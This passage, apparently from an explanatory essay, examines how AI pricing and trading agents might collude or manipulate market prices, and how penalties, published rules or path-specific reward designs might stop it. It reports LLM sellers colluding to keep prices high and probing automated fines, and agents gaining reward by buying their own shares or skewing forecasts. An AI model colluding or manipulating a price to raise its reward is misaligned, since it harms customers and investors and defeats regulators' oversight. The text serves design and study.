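A firm can also tell pricing agents built on language models not to collude. Garra reproduced the experiment by Fish and colleagues, then compared a warning with two stronger interventions. Each version had seven runs of 300 periods, with two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers.

- The warning told the sellers that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties.
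- The penalty reduced a seller's profit when prices stayed high. The sellers saw the lower profit but had no information about the penalty.
- The third seller chose a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 each period.

These are the results for the profit wording, which had produced the higher prices. The index here uses prices instead of profits.

| Intervention | Average price | Competitive price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
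|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.47 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.47 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty | $1.51 | $1.47 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller | $1.33 | $1.39 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

Seven runs is a small sample, and the reported significance tests compare the two wordings under each intervention, so they don't test whether prices differed from those with no intervention. With the undercutting wording, prices were already below the competitive level, and they were slightly higher with the warning ($1.45) than without it ($1.40).

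The penalty subtracts φ*X* from each period's profit. *X* is a running total of the seller's past overcharges that shrinks by a tenth each period, and φ (phi) is a detection probability that rises when prices have been high over the last 25 periods. Under Garra's settings, if both sellers charged $1.65 throughout, each would still earn about $269 per 1,000 customers after the penalty, compared with $223 under competition. Yet prices ended well below $1.65. The agents' notes gave no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator, so if the penalty lowered prices, it did so through the profits they saw.

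Adding the third seller had the largest effect, but part of that effect was ordinary competition, which lowers the competitive price itself. To copy this intervention, a regulator would need a real business with goods to sell.

### Published rules with automatic fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in a different market. Two firms each decided how much of two products to make, and the price of each product fell as its total supply rose. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. They were controlled by GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs. The test had 90 runs for each of three sets of rules.

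The first set had no rules against collusion. The second added a written ban to the instructions. The third published a list of offences and penalties, which a program enforced. It looked for signs of collusion such as specialisation and concentration, then issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms received a notice of their status every round and could recover their good standing by changing their behaviour.

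| | No rules | Written ban | Published rules and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion level, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average, and GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded more with it than without it. The fines worked much better, reducing the collusion level for all six pairings. But the program had to issue 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms kept testing the rules or failed to understand them.

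A fine deters collusion if its size, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from $100 to $120 a round, and the fine is 35% of the $120, or $42. The program must then catch the firm at least 48% of the time. This is feasible in a simulation where the program has access to every decision, but much harder for a regulator who sees only some of them.

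As in Byrd's experiment, the program that imposed the penalties relied on the same signs of collusion as the measure of success. The collusion level depends only on specialisation and concentration, so two firms could raise prices without increasing it if each made less of both products. Total profits fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much customers gained. Comparing the prices customers paid under the three sets of rules would be a better test.

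## AI objectives set by a market signal

The agents in the experiments could do little except trade or set prices. A firm could also make raising a price the goal of an agent that does other work, such as running a product team. That agent could raise the price by improving the company or by manipulating the price directly.

### Splitting a change in price

Write the price as *P*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the state of the company and *a* stands for the agent's own orders in the market. If the agent does nothing, the state is *s*₀ and there are no orders. The change that the agent causes then has two parts:

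$$P(s,a) - P(s_0,0) = \underbrace{P(s,0) - P(s_0,0)}_{\text{through the company}} + \underbrace{P(s,a) - P(s,0)}_{\text{through its orders}}$$

Suppose a company has a million shares trading at $50. An agent has $1 million of the company's money to spend this quarter, and its reward is the share price on the last day. It can improve a product, which will bring in $3 million and leave the company worth $2 million more after the expense, or $2 a share. Or it can buy the company's own shares. If this pushes the price from $50 to $53, the agent pays $51.50 on average and gets about 19,400 shares. It has overpaid by about $29,000, which costs the remaining shareholders three cents a share.

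| Use of the money | Change through the company | Change through the orders | Price on the last day | Price after the effect of the orders fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the product | +$2.00 | 0 | $52.00 | $52.00 |
| Buy shares | −$0.03 | +$3.00 | $52.97 | $49.97 |

The agent earns more by buying shares than by improving the product, but it would have improved the product if the same purchases had raised the price by only $1. So a share price might be a reasonable goal for an agent with a small budget if the company's shares are heavily traded, but a bad one if they rarely trade. This can also change over time, because once the agent has made the best improvements, the next one may add less to the price than buying shares would.

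The two parts can be hard to separate. If the company sells new shares while the price is $53, it does become richer, at the expense of the buyers.

### Incentives that a training method can hide

An agent that could gain by moving a price may never learn to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced terms for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the agent's score. It is revealed if the agent would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. The agent pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

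Some algorithms can change their own inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning what readers like or by making their tastes more predictable. Similarly, an algorithm that holds an asset can raise its value by publicly predicting that it will rise.

In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A trading agent that pushes up a price faces the same trade-off, since it overpays now and gains later. The researchers trained the test agent only on the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated, and with a simple learning method it almost never did.

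They then trained many such agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but the copying favoured agents whose earlier choices had left them in a good position. A trading firm could have the same problem if it trained twenty programs to maximise the next minute's profit and copied the most profitable ones every week.

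Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any copying. With the discount factor γ at zero, its update rule ignores later rewards, yet in three of five runs the agent cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the point earned by its previous cooperation and credited that point to its current choice. A developer therefore can't rely on training an agent only on immediate reward to keep it from learning a strategy whose reward comes later.

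Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefited another. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. A trading firm could rotate agents this way only in simulation, because there is only one real market.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent can also move a price without trading, if enough people act on its forecasts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about, and mention share prices as an example. They measure a model by its performative risk, the average error it makes on the outcomes that occur once people are using it:

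$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's settings, 𝒟(θ) for the pattern of outcomes when people act on the model, and ℓ for the error on an outcome *Z*. θ appears twice because a model can reduce its error either by fitting the outcomes better or by changing them.

We can adapt the simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues, a biased coin, to a share price. Suppose the share has a 70% chance of rising tomorrow if the published forecast is 50%, and every ten percentage points added to the forecast raise that chance by two points, because followers buy. If a model forecasts 70%, the share rises 74% of the time. With repeated retraining, the forecast moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually settles at 75%, where it matches how often the share rises. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

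At 75%, the average squared error is 0.1875, but a higher forecast can reduce it. If the forecaster publishes 83.3%, the share rises 76.7% of the time and the error falls to 0.1833. The forecast is now nearly seven points too high, but the outcome has become more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it. A forecaster that repeatedly refits its model to recent data stops at 75%, while one that tries different forecasts and keeps whichever scores best will end up overstating the chance of a rise.

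Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles at a stable point if the error function is smooth and bowl-shaped enough and outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. Later researchers looked for models with lower performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can even have the highest performative risk of any model, and develops ways to minimise that risk directly. Minimising it makes sense if accuracy is the only aim, but in the share example it leads to the exaggerated forecast. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field's aim as finding models that do well on the data they themselves bring about.

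*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes the need for accuracy from the wish to steer outcomes, and discusses performative power, a measure of how far a firm's algorithm can change the people it makes predictions about. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. A good track record is therefore not evidence that a forecaster didn't influence the outcome. The forecaster that settled at 75% has a perfect record, although its own forecasts raised the chance by five points.

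### Excluding one causal path from the reward

When an agent can earn its reward by an unwanted route, a designer can try to stop rewarding that route. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, first label part of the environment "delicate", meaning that a good reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. The market price of an asset is one of their examples, because influencing it on purpose may be illegal. They then calculate the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action.

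In one illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while an agent with the altered objective is rewarded as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. A trading agent built this way would have no reason to push a price up, but would still take advantage of a rise it had caused by accident.

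In the share-price example, if the designer marks the whole price as delicate, the agent is rewarded as if the price had stayed at $50, so it has no reason to improve the product either. The designer needs to exclude only the path from the agent's orders to the price. The reward is then *P*(*s*, 0), the price that would have resulted from the agent's work without its trades. Improving the product earns $52, and buying shares earns $49.97.

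Nobody can observe that price in a real market, and SEBI and Jane Street are arguing about the same missing number. Farquhar and colleagues say that experiments generally can't identify such effects more than one step ahead, although a simulator can calculate them. The designer also has to know every path by which the agent can affect the price. If the agent can issue misleading press releases, a reward that excludes only the effect of its orders will still encourage it to issue them.

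Removing the incentive doesn't prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger's news recommender, where it slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy. Rotating the recommenders slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it. Some drift remained under every approach. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they are shown. The method is safe only if the delicate part of the environment is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely harm it. Prices don't always meet that condition, as the Knight Capital and Citigroup cases show.

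### Agents paid in profit and forecasters scored on prices

We can now ask of any design whether the agent can affect the price, and whether it gains by doing so.

| Design | Can it affect the price? | Does it gain by doing so? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that trades for profit | Yes, with its orders | Yes, if a round trip, false order or outside contract pays |
| Forecaster trained on recorded prices | No | No |
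| Forecaster scored on a later market price | Yes, if it can trade or people act on its forecasts | Yes, if the price moves towards its forecast |
| Forecaster scored on an event it can't influence | Perhaps | No, unless it also holds bets |
| Trader in a market that decides a policy | Yes | Yes, if it profits from the decision |

If a firm excluded the price impact of a trading agent's orders from the agent's reward, the agent would buy far too much, like one trained on recorded prices. The firm could instead charge the agent what it paid for its shares but value its sales at what the price would have been without its orders, which the firm would have to estimate. The agent would then have a reason to keep its orders small and no reason to push the price up before selling.

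A forecaster whose rainfall predictions are scored against actual rainfall can't improve its score by moving the market price, though it may still move the price if traders read its forecasts. Scoring against events protects less against manipulation when people react to the forecast, as voters might, and gives no protection when the event is itself a price.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract on Polymarket, a platform where people bet on future events, that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader who owns the contract can try to trigger the payout by buying Bitcoin just before the window closes. After Polymarket launched the contract in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the ten seconds before each window closed.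 The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced near even, when a small change in Bitcoin's price could decide the payout. In those windows, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds.

Dai and colleagues identify 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the windows they class as manipulated and broke even in the rest. They selected these accounts by profit, so some may just have been lucky. The timing of the orders and the reversals are better evidence of manipulation. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which it soon calculated over the last 60 seconds, and the pattern largely disappeared. The account records don't show whether people or programs placed the orders, or whether any program had learned the strategy by itself. But a forecasting agent that could trade Bitcoin and was scored on these contracts would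 have the same incentive to manipulate the price.

### Does manipulation make prediction markets less accurate?

In a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. If manipulation mostly failed in such markets, their prices would be much safer goals for an AI system.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. The paper adds a manipulator to Kyle's model who wants the price to be near some target, which the other traders are unsure of. If they expect the manipulator to push the price up by five cents on average, they allow for it, and the expected push has no effect on the price. Only the unpredictable part of the manipulator's trading affects the price, and it acts like the random orders of uninformed traders.

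Informed traders profit more when there is more random trading. In Kyle's original model, which has a single informed trader, doubling the typical size of the random orders doubles that trader's expected profit. The price stays just as accurate because the informed trader doubles his orders too. If the higher profit leads others to do research and trade, the price becomes more accurate.

In his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson explains why this can be true even though any particular manipulator moves the price. If everyone else's actions stay fixed, buying raises the price. But the possibility of manipulation leads other traders to gather more information beforehand, and Hanson expects that effect to be larger on average. He cites supporting laboratory experiments and acknowledges that the argument is no absolute guarantee. In another laboratory experiment, Deck, Lin and Porter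 (2011) found that well-funded manipulators with a single aim can destroy a market's ability to aggregate information and can mislead people who rely on its prices.

In the largest field test, *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people trade in a play currency that they could convert into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to push each price up by five percentage points, push it down by five, or leave it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets was about ten points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

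Prices recovered faster in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, and in markets with more traders. After a week, 47% of the gap had closed in the markets with a Metaculus question, compared with 23% in the others, though chance could explain this difference. In markets with more traders than the median, 33% had closed, compared with 17% in the rest. A follow-up in 110 markets where traders could turn their winnings into dollars again found that prices recovered only partly within a week.

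Rasooly and Rozzi's results undermine the common claim that other traders quickly undo a manipulation, but they don't directly contradict Hanson and Oprea. The experiment measured how long a push lasts, not whether the possibility of manipulation makes prices more or less accurate. The bets were also small and random, so other traders had little reason to expect them.

Moving a market price can also be cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi studied only markets that would cost about $2 or less to move by five points. Suppose a forecaster predicts 70% and is scored against next week's market price, which would otherwise be 60%. Its squared error would be 0.01. If it spends $2 to raise the price by five points, and the price falls back at the average rate, the price will be about 63.7% next week. That reduces the squared error by 60%, to about 0.004, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the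 event.

The Bitcoin contracts are a clearer exception to Hanson and Oprea's argument. In Dai and colleagues' model, dealers know that a late purchase may come from a manipulator, so they adjust the price less after any late purchase, including an informed one. This makes Bitcoin easier to trade but its price less informative. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on new informed traders arriving, and there is probably no time for anyone to do more research ten seconds before the close.

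### Decisions taken by conditional markets

In the cases above, markets are used only to make predictions. In *Futarchy*, Robin Hanson proposes using them to govern as well. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a proposal would become law when betting market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure. One market would take bets on welfare if the proposal passes, and another on welfare if it fails. After the decision, the organiser would cancel and refund all bets in the market whose condition didn't occur.

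The refunds create a new way to gain. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse one. Suppose a city will choose whichever of two projects the market rates more likely to succeed. The market puts project A's chance at 70%, but it is really 80%. It puts project B's chance at 30%, but it is really 60%. A trader who knows this can expect to make at most 10 cents a contract by buying A, but up to 30 cents by buying B if the city chooses B. She therefore buys B and sells A until B is ahead. The city then chooses B, the worse project, and her trades on A are refunded.

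Other traders have an outside interest in the decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes attacks on organisations that would approve a proposal if the market expected it to raise the price of their digital token by at least 2%. In one example, a consultant asks for $1 million for useless work. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. To get it approved, the consultant has to hold the "pass" price at $1.02 by buying tokens for four cents more than they would be worth. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at that price, the consultant loses $400,000 but gains $1 million. As with Athena's closing prices, an outside payment covers the trading loss. If the proposal fails, the consultant's trades are refunded and the only loss is the cost of submitting it.

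A reply to that post argues that this is unlikely to work in practice. An organisation that approves one such payment will probably approve more, so its token should fall by much more than 2%. If the token were worth only $0.90 after the proposal passed, the consultant would have to overpay by 12 cents per token, losing $1.2 million on the same 10 million tokens.

Another attack works by changing the organisation's circumstances instead of trading. A firm that supplies an important service asks $500,000 for a renewal worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the "fail" price from $1.00 to $0.965, and the proposal passes. The prices are accurate, because the organisation would be worse off without the service. In the share-price formula, the threat acts entirely through the state of the organisation, so excluding the agent's orders from its reward would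 not remove the incentive to make threats.

Conditional prices can also mislead without any manipulation. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that they measure correlation rather than the effects of a decision. People with high vitamin D may live longer because they tend to be richer and thinner, and a market on lifespan given high vitamin D would reflect that. Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices are biased when new information arrives after traders set them but before somebody decides. In an experiment it discusses, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organisers would reveal which kind B was before choosing the coin with the higher price. Traders paid far more than 59 cents for B because they would get a refund if it turned out to be the kind that always lands tails.

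Hanson recommends deciding immediately after the prices form and letting people with inside information trade. Making some of the decisions at random also removes the bias. These measures help when nobody is trying to manipulate the market, but a proposer can create the bias on purpose by leaving an important detail open until after trading starts.

### Where the comparison with trading fails

Large stock markets have many traders looking for mispriced shares and a regulator that can inspect the orders. An AI system's goal might instead depend on a market with a few dozen traders, or on a private one inside a company. The Manifold experiment suggests that if an agent pushed the price in such a market, the effect could last for weeks. The agent would earn little trading profit this way, but it wouldn't need any if its reward were the price itself.

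Most of the trading agents could take only a few actions. A general agent in a company might also write to customers, publish results, change the accounts or hire people. This gives it many more honest ways to raise a price, and many ways to manipulate the price without trading. A designer would struggle to list all these manipulations, and a regulator looking only at orders would miss most of them. Having more actions also makes learning by trial and error much slower, so experiments with six actions may overstate how quickly a general agent would discover a manipulation. But a language model might not need trial and error, because it has probably read about spoofing and false rumours.

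Agents trained only on profit also have no reason to avoid manipulation unless it reduces their profit. Language models have other training, which can outweigh an instruction to make money, as it did when Claude 2.1 abandoned some of its pricing runs in Fish and colleagues' experiments. Simulations with profit-only agents may therefore overstate how much a language model would manipulate. But if a firm keeps training the model on profit, or keeps copying whichever version earned the most, it may gradually select for versions without that restraint, much as the copying in Krueger's experiments favoured agents that cooperated with their future selves.
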